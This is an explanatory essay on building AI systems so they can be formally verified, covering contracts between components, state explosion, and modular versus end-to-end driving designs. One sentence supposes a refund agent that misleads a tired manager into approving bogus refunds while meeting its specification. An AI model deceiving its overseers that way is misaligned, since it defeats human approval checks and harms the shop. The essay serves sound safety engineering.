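# System architectures that keep AI verification scalable and compositional

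## Why an AI system is hard to verify as a whole

Verification means showing that a system's behaviour meets a precise requirement, either by mathematical proof or by statistical evidence with a stated bound on the error. Chip designers do it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs in device drivers and embedded software. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) proposed extending the practice to systems that contain machine learning, under the name Verified AI. These systems are hard to verify because they have far too many possible situations to examine one by one, and some of their parts were produced by training and have no design document. Architecture is of interest because verification may remain feasible if engineers build a system from parts that a machine can check separately, and can derive a result about the whole from the results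 about the parts.

### The basic terms in one small agent

A shop might let an AI agent handle refunds. A language model reads customers' mail, looks up their orders, requests approval from staff and sends payments, using a software tool for each task. The shop requires a member of staff to approve any refund over 200 euros before it is sent. Written precisely enough for a machine to evaluate, this rule is a *specification*, a statement of which behaviours are acceptable. Each run of the agent produces a *trace*, the sequence of states or events it passes through. In one trace, mail arrives, the agent finds the order and requests approval, a manager agrees, and the agent sends the payment. Verifying the agent against the rule means showing that it produces no trace in which a refund over 200 euros is sent without prior approval, or putting a reliable upper bound on the probability of such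 a trace.

The rule against unapproved payments is a *safety property*. It requires that something bad never happens, and any violation shows up after finitely many steps, here when the unapproved payment leaves. "Every justified claim eventually gets paid" is different because, however long the customer has waited, the money could still arrive tomorrow. A program watching the trace can block an unapproved payment, but it can never identify a step at which the requirement of eventual payment was violated.

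Whether the agent keeps to the rule also depends on things outside it, such as whether anyone except staff can write to the approval log, and whether the bank pays twice if the connection drops and the agent repeats a request. A *world model* is a formal description of the environment that covers such facts, and the guarantee holds only relative to it. The world model is therefore part of the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. The trusted base also includes the compiler, the hardware and the program that checks the proof. The proof checker can be small. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts it at a few hundred lines of human-written code, which people can understand without understanding the proof. Hardware is a weaker point, and the same paper notes that attackers have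 broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines they run on.

None of this shows that the shop chose the right rule. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda first drafted by Dawn Song, Lan Xue, Luke Ong and five others, separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). An agent would still satisfy the specification on every trace if its messages misled a tired manager into approving bogus refunds.

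### State explosion

Suppose the refund system has ten components, such as the mailbox reader, the approval log and the payment queue, and each can be in any of 100 states. A state of the whole system combines one state from each component, so there are 100^10, or 10^20, joint states. A program that examined a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years to examine them all, and an eleventh component would multiply that time by 100. Engineers call this growth *state explosion*. The 10^20 figure is an upper bound, since the system may never reach most of these states. Symbolic methods can also treat huge sets of states as a single formula, and they have greatly advanced hardware verification. But they depend on regularities in the design, and the same growth returns where the design lacks them.

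Checking ten components of 100 states each separately covers 1,000 states. Someone must then check the connections between them. For example, if the payment queue relies on the approval log never listing the same approval twice, someone must check that the log never does. A component contract states in writing what a component may rely on and what it must then deliver. Ten components in a chain have nine connections, each with at most 10,000 pairs of states, for a total of at most 90,000 pairs. Even if every component connects to every other, the 45 connections have at most 450,000 pairs, which a laptop can check in moments.

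This arithmetic assumes that each connection involves only two components. If all ten components read and write one shared database, a change by any of them can disrupt any other, and checking the connections may require considering all ten at once, which brings the count back to 10^20. A requirement on a total has a similar effect. "The shop refunds no more than 10,000 euros a day" applies to every component that can issue money, and checking them in pairs can't verify it unless the designers first give each component a fixed share of the budget. When the right response to a message depends on everything that came before, the interface may have as many states as the component behind it, so splitting the system saves little work.

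### What complexity theory rules out

A better algorithm might make it unnecessary to divide the system. Many verification tools turn their question into satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any assignment of values to yes/no variables makes a logical formula true. Seven variables are enough to encode one component's 100 states, so 70 describe the refund system at one moment and 3,500 describe a trace of 50 steps. The tool writes a formula that is true only when these variables describe a trace that the system can produce and that breaks the rule being checked. If no assignment makes the formula true, no trace of that length breaks the rule.

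The Exponential Time Hypothesis, for a quarter of a century the standard reason to think that the worst cases of SAT take exponential time, is false. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. It states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT (formulas whose clauses have three variables each) needs time 2^(cn) on n variables. OpenAI announced the refutation on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with an algorithm whose core an internal model had found on 16 October without human input. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

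The consequences for verification are easy to overstate. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, for n variables and m clauses, as

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √log n).

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, but only slightly. With logarithms to base two and the hidden constant set to one, a formula with a million variables would have an exponent of about 0.97 million, compared with a million for trying every assignment. The actual constants are much worse. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's parameters that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers every formula that any computer could store. SAT solvers already do far better than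 exhaustive search on many practical formulas, and the new result neither explains nor improves their performance.

Older lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis, or its stronger variant SETH, have lost their support, though as Computational Complexity points out, they may still be true. For example, under the hypothesis, no algorithm could find k mutually connected points in a network of n points much faster than the obvious n^k search, which grows in a way similar to state explosion. That conclusion now needs another argument, as does any claim that verification must take exponential time if it relies on the hypothesis.

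It is still unknown whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, judged that OpenAI's earlier release of 372 solved problems brought us no closer to an answer, and the SAT algorithm is far too slow to give subexponential algorithms for all of NP. Verification often goes beyond NP in any case. Deciding whether a network of finite-state components can ever reach a bad joint state, with no limit on the length of the trace, is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. Seshia and colleagues recall a further limit that doesn't depend on any conjecture. For linear hybrid systems, which mix discrete modes with continuously changing quantities such as speed, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the system reaches a given state. Engineers must therefore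 restrict themselves to tractable classes of system or accept methods that sometimes give no answer or miss a violation.

### Three separate demands

The case for dividing a system is therefore the same as it was before October 2026. Division reduces the effort of verification, but people also want other things from a verification method. A method is *automated* if each check takes little human work. It is *scalable* if the effort required grows slowly with the size of the system. It is *compositional* if a result about the whole follows from results about the parts and a check of how they connect, so that engineers can reuse the result for one part when its neighbour changes. A method can have some of these properties and lack others. A program that explores all the joint states of the refund system needs no human help but does not scale. A mathematician's proof that covers any number of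 identical components scales perfectly but may take months of expert labour. A large automated test of the assembled system can need little human work or computation, but engineers must run it again if they replace the payment queue.

Growing autonomy makes each of them harder to meet. *The Singapore Consensus* defines an AI agent as an AI that, with little or no human oversight, plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its environment, for instance by creating files, using the web or delegating to other agents. When a person approves each step, their judgement fills the gaps in the specification. Without that person, a machine has to make all of those checks at the agent's pace.

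AI systems are also growing quickly. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI set 10,000 autonomous agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and The Next Web reported that the run lasted 88 hours. If all the agents worked throughout, that is about a century of agent time in less than four days. If each agent had only 100 possible states, the system would have 10^20,000 joint states. Even checking pairs of agents starts to become a burden at this size, since 10,000 agents form nearly 50 million pairs, and a sensible design would have to forbid most pairs from communicating.

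Delegation is the biggest obstacle to compositional verification. A proof about ten connected components depends on their number and connections staying the same. An agent that starts a helper, writes a script and gives the helper access to it adds new components and connections during the run. Earlier results still apply only if the architecture fixes in advance what any new component may do.

### What learned components add

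Even a conventional program with 10^20 joint states was written to do something in particular. A *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training, often lacks a precisely defined task. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for a module that tells humans from other objects in a camera image. Its developers have examples of correct answers, but these cover a finite set of pictures, whereas a specification has to cover every picture the camera might take. The refund agent's language model has the same problem, because no document defines which of all possible letters amount to a justified claim.

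A language model also has too many possible inputs to check individually. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), there are 10^5,000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. The model processes each input using billions of trained numbers that act together and are not divided into procedures that a verifier could check one at a time. Further training changes those numbers, so a proof about the old model does not apply to the new one.

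More computing power does not solve the problem of verifying a system in an open environment. The usual way to handle an unknown environment is to assume it can do anything within broad limits and prove that the system still behaves correctly. This works for a device driver because its environment can act only through a narrow interface. Seshia and colleagues observe that in rush-hour traffic, engineers may be unable even to list the relevant variables. A model loose enough to include everything will always include a motorist who swerves into the car, and it produces so many spurious alarms that the results are useless.

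Testing avoids these problems but gives up most of the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day. Tests can sometimes support a numerical estimate, but only under certain conditions. They also infer that a self-driving car that has gone a million miles without an intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. This is somewhat optimistic, because the usual 95 per cent upper bound after no failures over that distance is about three failures per million miles. Either figure holds only while driving conditions resemble those in the test, and those conditions may change if other drivers begin to behave differently around such cars.

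### Two frameworks for the whole problem

Seshia and colleagues start from the three inputs to any formal verification: a model of the system S, a model of its environment E, and the property Φ that S must satisfy in E. AI makes all three hard to write down. It also creates difficulties for the tools that take them as input and for the design process around them. The paper describes five challenges and proposes a principle for addressing each.

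| Challenge | Why AI makes it harder | Proposed principle |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Unknown variables, unpredictable people | Identify the assumptions the system needs; gather data actively |
| Writing the specification | No exact definition of tasks such as recognising a person | Specify end-to-end behaviour; develop quantitative specifications |
| Modelling systems that learn | Large, non-linear components that change with new data | Abstract the component into a simpler model; have it supply explanations |
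| Computational engines | Need for realistic test data and numerical answers | Randomised and quantitative formal methods |
| Correct-by-construction design | No theory for composing learned and conventional parts | Synthesise components from examples and a specification; combine design-time with run-time checks |

The first two principles shape an architecture most directly. The designers look for a set of assumptions A that is sufficient for Φ and that the car can monitor as it drives, so they don't have to model all of traffic. Ideally A is as weak as possible, but the designers may have to accept a stronger assumption because A must also be easy to monitor. The property Φ describes the behavior of the whole car, which must keep a minimum distance from every object. Engineers can state that exactly without defining "pedestrian".

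*Guaranteed safe AI*, the family of approaches that Dalrymple and colleagues define, has a similar structure, and Seshia is an author of both papers. It consists of a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model must cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification, including too much rather than too little where feasible. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. "Safety" here is broader than the safety property in the refund example and includes any of the most important requirements on the system.

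Guarantees vary in strength. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ad hoc testing is at level 1 and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is at level 9. In their view, strong guarantees begin at level 8. They rank world models and specifications on separate scales, and a high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. In their simplest example, the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so even a flawless proof about n steps supports a confidence of only (1 − ε)^n in the real outcome. If ε is 1 in 10,000, that confidence is 37 per cent after 10,000 steps.

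Both papers call for compositional verification, and both face the same problem. The standard method divides the requirement on the whole system into requirements on its parts, but a part such as the image recogniser has no exact requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the task as "compositional verification without compositional specifications". Following Seshia's later work, they propose inferring the division, and the conditions at each interface, from the requirement on the whole system. For the car, this means starting from the required minimum distance and working out which recognition errors the braking system can tolerate.

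## Deciding where to divide the system

A verifier can work out which recognition errors a braking system tolerates only if recognition and braking are separate components with a clearly defined output passing between them. Designers decide early how to divide the system, and that choice determines much of what a verifier can do later. In a *modular* design for a self-driving car, one component finds the objects in the sensor data, another plans a path around them and a third steers, and engineers fix the format in which each passes on its results. In an *end-to-end* design, a single network trained on examples of driving turns camera images directly into a path or steering commands. Many designs fall in between, with several trained modules that pass each other long lists of numbers that people can't read.

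### A test for a boundary

A good boundary lets engineers specify each side without describing the internals of the other. The refund agent's payment queue has such a boundary. Its specification can require it to pay more than 200 euros only if the approval log contains a staff member's approval of that amount for that order. This rule does not depend on the language model, so the shop can replace the model and keep the proof about the queue. A cut through the middle of a neural network is a poor boundary. If the first half sends the second half 500 numbers for each photograph, engineers can define the correct numbers only as those that lead the second half to a good result, so the first half's specification depends on the second half. Even a good boundary can leave one side without an exact specification, as with the car's image recogniser.

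Verification is also easier when interfaces are narrow, typed and observable. If two yes/no signals cross an interface, a machine can try all four combinations; with 20 signals there are about a million, and with a camera image there are far too many to try. A typed interface declares the fields, ranges and meaning of each message, so software can reject a malformed one before it has any effect. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, argues that such interfaces turn a model's free-form output into either a valid command or a usable error report. After a failure, a log of what crossed an observable interface shows which side broke its specification. Observability also lets a monitor check a proof's assumptions while the system runs.

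Designers can also divide a system by the time scale of its goals. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) separates a car's short-term goals, such as keeping its distance, from manoeuvres such as overtaking and from completing the journey. Engineers can usually formalise the short-term goals and meet them with established control theory, so it makes sense to put them in a separate component. Manoeuvres are the hardest of the three because they combine safety requirements with other people's unpredictable behaviour.

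### Symbolic decision-makers

One way to get a narrow interface is to put the decisions in a small program of explicit rules and leave perception and motor control to other components. Dennis describes in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* how she, Michael Fisher and other researchers have built and checked such programs. The programs use the BDI model, named after an agent's beliefs (its information about the world), desires (its long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is actively pursuing).

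Perception components reduce the sensor data to yes/no statements such as "obstacle" and "path", which the agent stores as beliefs. The agent sends back a command, which a control system carries out. Dennis's smallest example has two rules: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow the path if there is one. The requirement is that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. A *model checker*, a program that explores every possible execution of a system, has only four cases to examine. If the programmer gave the path rule priority, the checker finds the mistake in the case with both an obstacle and a path. The errors this method finds typically involve several things happening at once.

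Verification takes more work when an agent's beliefs can change at every step. A cruise-control agent receives four signals: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. If any of the 16 combinations can arrive at any time, checking one property takes 32 minutes and covers 4,906 states. The researchers then assumed that drivers never press both pedals at once and accelerate only when it is safe. This reduced the check to 1,677 states and just over 8 minutes, but the result holds only if drivers behave as assumed. They therefore generated a runtime monitor from the same assumptions. To test it, they removed the software's power to override a driver who accelerates unsafely. The altered program failed the check without the assumptions but still passed the one that relied on them. In a motorway simulation where the driver could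 accelerate at will, the monitor detected the violation and raised a warning.

The division also lets engineers choose a different tool for each side. For a convoy of self-driving cars, the researchers used one model checker to prove that a car never starts to join until it believes the leader has confirmed. They used another, which can model time, to prove that if a car receives the leader's agreement, the car ahead has already made room.

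These results have been demonstrated only for small programs, and they cover only beliefs and commands. They give no protection if perception misses the obstacle or the brakes fail. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a specialist workshop, gives the example of a system that sees a person pictured on the side of a moving bus and infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road. An agent would then brake for the picture even if its rules were perfectly verified. Verification of the symbolic part can also have gaps. The specification for a search-and-rescue rover required it to choose the location with the strongest heat signal, but the researchers proved this only for particular assumed locations.

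In this approach, which Sifakis and Harel call *relative verification*, engineers verify the parts that contain no AI and assume the AI parts are correct. Sifakis and Harel consider it the best verification available for a mixed system. Someone must still define what "correct" means for the AI parts, presumably in terms of probabilities.

### Symbolic seams

A BDI agent needs programmers to write its decision rules by hand, which is impractical for a job like reading customers' letters. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, propose keeping learned components wherever they are useful and making the connections between them explicit. Their setting is *neuro-symbolic* AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or logic. At each connection they place a *symbolic seam*, a checkpoint that works like a function:

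(incoming message, rules version v) → (outgoing message, status, decision record)

Both messages at the seam have declared types, and the decision record contains the version of the rules and the evidence for the outcome. In one example, a company with an assistant that answers questions and starts workflows introduces a new approval rule. If the model learned the old rule in training, the company must retrain it and test everything again. If the rule is scattered across prompts, staff can edit them but have no defined way to check the result. With a seam, the company issues a new version of the rules, repeats the tests at that seam and can return to the old version if the tests fail. It can also replace the model behind the seam, provided the messages keep their types.

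A boundary between components guarantees only that the declared interface can be checked. A refund request may have a valid order number and a genuine approval but still be based on a misread letter. For components whose output varies randomly, Schuler and colleagues want the type to include statistical properties, such as how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy. That match can't be checked from a single message, and their paper, an architectural argument without experiments, lists designing such contracts as an open problem. Farrell and colleagues also judge that interfaces between symbolic, learned and control components are underdeveloped.

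Experiments support a related design. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) split simulated household tasks into two phases. In the first, a vision-language model explores the rooms and collects facts such as "the apple is inside the fridge". The second phase receives only these facts and a table linking each name to an object in the scene. A language model then writes the plan while software blocks every action whose preconditions do not hold. By induction over the steps, every finished plan is executable according to the symbolic description of the household. It is also executable in the simulator if that description is sound and the table is accurate.

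An executable plan may still fail to reach the goal, so the system also searches among the permitted plans. In ALFWorld, one of the two test environments, the blocking alone or the search alone solved under a third of the tasks, and together they solved over 95 per cent. The smallest version, with 4 billion parameters, scored 32 percentage points higher in one environment and 63 points higher in the other than a 27-billion-parameter model that chose its actions directly from images. Most of the remaining failures were in the first phase, where the formal constraints have no effect. Unlike traffic, the simulated households had fixed, known rules.

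### The structured middle path in driving

Car developers have mostly moved away from narrow interfaces. A typical object detector passes on a box and a label, which drops context that could help later decisions (Kapse, 2026, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*). General Motors proposes to send both explicit outputs and this richer context. In *Compound AI* (2026), Agarwal, who directs the company's onboard autonomy work, describes a trajectory generator that receives a readable list of tracked objects and a map, along with the *embeddings* (learned lists of numbers) from which another component decoded them. Guardrails then check the proposed trajectory against physics, the drivable space and safety margins. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar design, with embeddings as a rich interface between components and explicit objects and road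 elements alongside them for validation.

With this arrangement, engineers can compare the decoded objects with labelled data, and software can test each trajectory for collisions with those objects. But the embeddings have no specification, so nobody can prove that the trajectory generator responds correctly to the objects on the list. The guardrails can also fail if the shared encoder misses a cyclist, because the cyclist may then be absent from both the calculations that produce the trajectory and the list used to check it.

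Readable outputs can also give a false impression of how the car makes decisions. *MAP* (2025) reports that disabling the outputs of several perception modules in an existing driving model only slightly worsened its performance, possibly because the planner made little use of them. An interface supports a proof about the planner only if everything the planner receives passes through it. In these designs, the final trajectory is the only point that cannot be bypassed, and both companies place their strictest check there.

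At Waymo, that check is partly learned. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate, AI-based layer that acts as a "hard backstop" when a proposed path breaks a limit or risks a collision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president says that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. These are company claims. General Motors gives no measurements, and the safety record Waymo cites covers its whole service, so it can't show how much the validation layer or the readable objects contribute.

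### What fixed interfaces cost

The main objection to fixed interfaces is that designers must decide in advance what the next component will need. A planner that receives only boxes and labels cannot react to where a pedestrian is looking. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) gives the usual argument for passing dense learned features instead, which is that they preserve information about the scene and limit the accumulation of errors. Tesla abandoned its modular design even though it was easier to debug. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, explained that "codifying human values was really difficult" (quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). Schuler and colleagues concede that end-to-end training can perform better because it exploits connections between parts that a modular design would keep separate.

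Experiments on learned driving systems partly support the objection. *Perception in Plan* (2025) found that a model that processed the scene again for each step of its path did better than one that processed it only once, before planning. In *DriveWLA* (2026), one module interprets the scene and another predicts the future. Blocking the flow of information between them in either direction lowered performance, and blocking both directions lowered it further. But driving also got worse when information could flow back to these modules from the one that chooses actions, so adding connections does not always help.

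The clearest measurement of interface width supports the opposite conclusion. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) varied the number of *scene tokens* passed from perception to planning. Each token is a list of numbers describing one patch of the surroundings. They tested the resulting planners on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes.

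| Scene tokens | Routes completed successfully | Average error against recorded driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
| 6,000 | 42.0% | 1.53 m |
| 1,500 | 48.2% | 1.43 m |
| 375 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| 240 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

Narrowing the interface raised the success rate by 21 points, but narrowing it too far erased most of the gain. The error against recorded driving barely changed between 10,000 and 375 tokens, so a developer who looked only at recordings would have missed the improvement. Holtz and colleagues suspect that with too many tokens the planner memorises irrelevant landmarks, which would explain why discarding information helped. The tokens are still unreadable, so the experiment supports narrow interfaces but not symbolic ones.

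Developers can also get some of the benefit of perception modules without keeping an interface. *PRIX* (2025) reports that a driving model trained on planning alone scored 70.4 on the NAVSIM benchmark, and that adding perception tasks to the training raised the score. In *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026) improved six driving models by using perception modules only as teachers during training, though the largest gain was modest, from 46.3 to 47.7 on a harder version of the benchmark. They discard the teachers before the car drives, so no readable output remains to check. A team that optimises only for driving scores therefore has little reason to keep the interface that a verifier needs.

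Robotics offers a more direct comparison. *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm controller whose perception module passes object shapes, possible grasps and a symbolic goal, such as crackers on a tray, to a conventional planner. On real robots, including a set-up run by an outside team, the controller achieved a higher average success rate than an end-to-end model fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations. On five of nine tasks in a simulated benchmark, it beat every end-to-end model that had not been trained on data from the benchmark's own setting. The modules also made failures traceable. Most came from unstable grasps, because the robot looks only once before carrying out the whole plan. Real-world success rose from 40 to 60 per cent when *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added an explicit plan to a learned robot controller, though it also changed the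 training method.

So an explicit interface does not always reduce performance, at least in tasks that break naturally into discrete steps. Whether it does in driving is still an open question, and Kapse notes that the field has no standard benchmarks for a fair comparison. Designers can limit any loss of performance by dividing the system only where a requirement makes it necessary. The rule about refunds over 200 euros concerns what leaves the system, so one boundary just before the payment queue is enough, and everything upstream of it can remain a single network. A rule that the shop refunds only justified claims needs a boundary further inside the system, at a point where someone can define "justified".

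## Contracts between components

Once designers have chosen a boundary, they need to specify what each side must provide to the other. A *component contract* is a pair (A, G), where the component must deliver the guarantee G as long as the assumption A holds. For example, a warehouse robot might have three components. Its localiser estimates the robot's position to within 0.2 m. Its planner chooses a route that stays at least 0.5 m from every obstacle, measured from the estimated position, but this guarantee holds only if the estimate is off by at most 0.3 m. Its motors follow the route to within 0.1 m. The robot as a whole must never come closer than 0.1 m to an obstacle.

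Contracts suit projects in which different teams or companies build the parts. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007), an early account of the theory, describes the behaviour expected of a component as one or more pairs of assumptions and promises. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023) explain in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* that, with such pairs, a company can build one component itself and give a supplier the contract for another. The assembled system meets its requirement if both components satisfy their contracts and the contracts together imply that requirement.

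### What it means to satisfy a contract

Incer and colleagues define contracts using sets. They start from the set of all conceivable behaviours, where a behaviour records everything that happens in one run. The assumption and the guarantee are each a set of behaviours. So is a component, which consists of the behaviours it permits. Connecting two components leaves only the behaviours that both permit. A component M satisfies the contract (A, G) if

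M ∩ A ⊆ G,

that is, if every behaviour that M permits and that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. If the position estimate is off by 0.4 m, the planner can steer the robot into a wall without breaking its contract.

The planner's guarantee can therefore explicitly allow every behaviour in which the assumption fails without changing which planners satisfy the contract. Replacing G with G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A contains all behaviours outside A, puts a contract into *saturated* form. The planner's saturated guarantee is "the estimated clearance is at least 0.5 m or the error exceeds 0.3 m". Each obligation then has only one written form, which makes contracts easy to compare.

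Two tests check a saturated contract for contradictions. The contract is *compatible* if A is not empty, meaning at least one environment meets the assumption, and *consistent* if G is not empty, meaning a working component can satisfy the contract.

One contract *refines* another if it has a weaker assumption and a stronger guarantee. For saturated contracts, (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G. Any component that satisfies (A′, G′) then also satisfies (A, G), so engineers can use it wherever the system requires a component that satisfies (A, G).

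### Combining two contracts

The basic rule for combining components is short. If M1 ensures P under assumption A, and M2 ensures A, then M1 and M2 together ensure P. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, write it as

⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩ imply ⟨true⟩ M1 ∥ M2 ⟨P⟩,

where "true" stands for no assumption and ∥ for running two components together. The rule is valid because connecting M1 to M2 can only remove behaviours, so A still holds when both are running.

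For the robot, M1 is the planner, M2 is the localiser and A is "the error is at most 0.3 m". The localiser errs by at most 0.2 m, so A holds and the planner keeps an estimated clearance of 0.5 m. Even if the localiser's error and the motors' error both bring the robot closer to the obstacle, the true clearance is at least 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2 m. This calculation takes the positions of the obstacles from the world model, so an unmapped pallet would invalidate it.

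The rule proves a single property. To obtain a contract for the assembled pair, which engineers can then combine with further components, they use the composition formula:

G = G1 ∩ G2

A = (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬G1 ∪ ¬G2

The first line means that the pair delivers both guarantees. The second gives what the pair still needs from its surroundings. Behaviours in A1 ∩ A2 are acceptable because they meet both assumptions. Behaviours in ¬G1 would violate the first component's guarantee, so that component already prevents them and the surroundings don't have to. Likewise, the second component prevents behaviours in ¬G2. Incer and colleagues derive the formula from the requirement that each component, together with the surroundings, form an acceptable environment for the other.

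The robot's localiser has no assumption, so A1 contains every behaviour. The set A includes all behaviours with an error of at most 0.3 m, from A1 ∩ A2, and all behaviours with an error above 0.2 m, from ¬G1. Together these cover everything, so the localiser and planner need nothing from their surroundings. If the localiser could err by up to 0.4 m, A would exclude behaviours with an error between 0.3 and 0.4 m. The pair would then work only in a building that prevents such errors, perhaps with extra markers on the walls.

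The formula gives wrong answers for unsaturated contracts. Suppose the localiser keeps its error within 0.2 m only when the lights are on. Without saturation, ¬G1 contains every behaviour with an error above 0.2 m, including errors of 5 m in the dark. The formula would treat all of these as behaviours that the localiser prevents, and would wrongly imply that the robot can work in the dark. After saturation, ¬G1 contains only errors above 0.2 m with the lights on, which the localiser does prevent. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives a version for unsaturated contracts, which replaces ¬G1 with A1 ∩ ¬G1 and ¬G2 with A2 ∩ ¬G2, and saturates the guarantees as it combines them.

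The formula extends to any finite number of components. According to *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), the result is the strongest contract that every system will meet if its components satisfy their own contracts. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) formalises the definitions of refinement and composition so that a computer can check proofs about them. A program can't list an infinite set of behaviours, so practical tools represent such sets with formulas. *Pacti* (2023), for example, describes a tool that represents assumptions and guarantees as constraints on the system's variables.

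### Replacing a component

Engineers can also use a contract to check which parts they can replace. If a new localiser errs by at most e metres, the true clearance is at least 0.5 − e − 0.1 metres, provided the planner's assumption holds. The required clearance of 0.1 m therefore allows any error up to 0.3 m, which is also the most the planner tolerates.

| New localiser | Refines the old contract? | Meets the planner's assumption? | Guaranteed true clearance |
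|---|---|---|---|
| Errs by at most 0.1 m | Yes | Yes | 0.3 m |
| Errs by at most 0.3 m | No | Yes | 0.1 m |
| Errs by at most 0.35 m | No | No | None |
| Errs by at most 0.1 m with the lights on | No | Only with the lights on | 0.3 m with the lights on, otherwise none |

Nobody has to recheck the planner in any of these cases, because its contract does not depend on which localiser the robot uses. The localiser with an error of 0.3 m is worse than the original but still good enough, so requiring a replacement to refine the old contract would reject a usable part. With an error of 0.35 m, the subtraction still gives a clearance of 0.05 m, but that figure is not valid because the planner no longer guarantees 0.5 m.

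Engineers can use an operation called the *quotient* to calculate what a missing part must do. Given the contract for the whole system and the contract for the existing parts, it produces the least demanding contract for the missing part that will complete the system. For the robot without a localiser, the quotient limits the localiser's error to at most 0.3 m whenever the planner and motors meet their contracts. The company can send this requirement to suppliers without revealing how its planner works.

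Replacing a component is safe only with respect to the properties its contract covers. A localiser might be accurate to 0.1 m but deliver each estimate half a second late. If the robot moves at 1 m/s, it will have travelled another half metre by the time the planner uses the estimate. The contract must therefore define the error at the moment of use, or a second contract must limit the delay. For the second case, Incer and colleagues describe *merging*, which combines contracts that different teams have written for the same component, such as one for function and one for timing. An error bound that holds only 99.9 per cent of the time needs a probabilistic contract, and a bound for a neural network needs verification methods designed for such networks.

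### When components rely on each other

The basic rule goes in one direction, from the localiser to the planner, but real components often depend on each other. Suppose the localiser's camera images blur when the robot moves fast, so it keeps its error within 0.2 m only if the speed stays below 1 m/s. The planner keeps the speed below 1 m/s only if the error is at most 0.3 m. Each component supplies what the other needs, but this does not by itself prove that both promises hold, because each promise depends on the other.

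The conclusion does not follow. If the robot moves too fast and the error is too large throughout a run, the localiser and the planner have both kept their contracts, because each one's assumption failed. The contracts can't rule this run out. The composition formula gives the same result, since the assumption it produces excludes exactly the runs in which speed and error are both too high, and the surroundings have to prevent those runs.

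Induction over time solves the problem if the contracts describe individual steps. Each component must keep its guarantee at a given step if its assumption has held up to that point. The localiser's estimate must also depend only on images from earlier steps, so that its guarantee at step t requires a low speed only up to step t − 1. The robot starts at rest, so its first estimate is accurate. The planner therefore chooses a low speed, which makes the next estimate accurate, and so on. Neither component can be the first to break its guarantee, because its assumption would still hold at that point. If each component needed the other's guarantee at the same step, neither guarantee could be established first and the argument would fail.

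*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses a small example to show why this works for safety properties but not for all requirements. Two processes each have one variable, initially 0, and repeatedly copy the other's value into their own. Suppose each process guarantees that its variable is always 0 if the other's is always 0. Neither variable can be the first to change, so both stay at 0. Now suppose each process guarantees instead that its variable will eventually equal 1 if the other's does. Both processes meet this guarantee too, because they copy each other's values, but both variables stay at 0 forever. Failing to reach 1 doesn't happen at any particular step, so there is no first violation for the induction to rule out.

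Abadi and Lamport require a component's guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption about its environment. Under the obvious contract, "if the environment meets the assumption, the component meets the guarantee", a component could break its guarantee first as long as the environment broke the assumption later.

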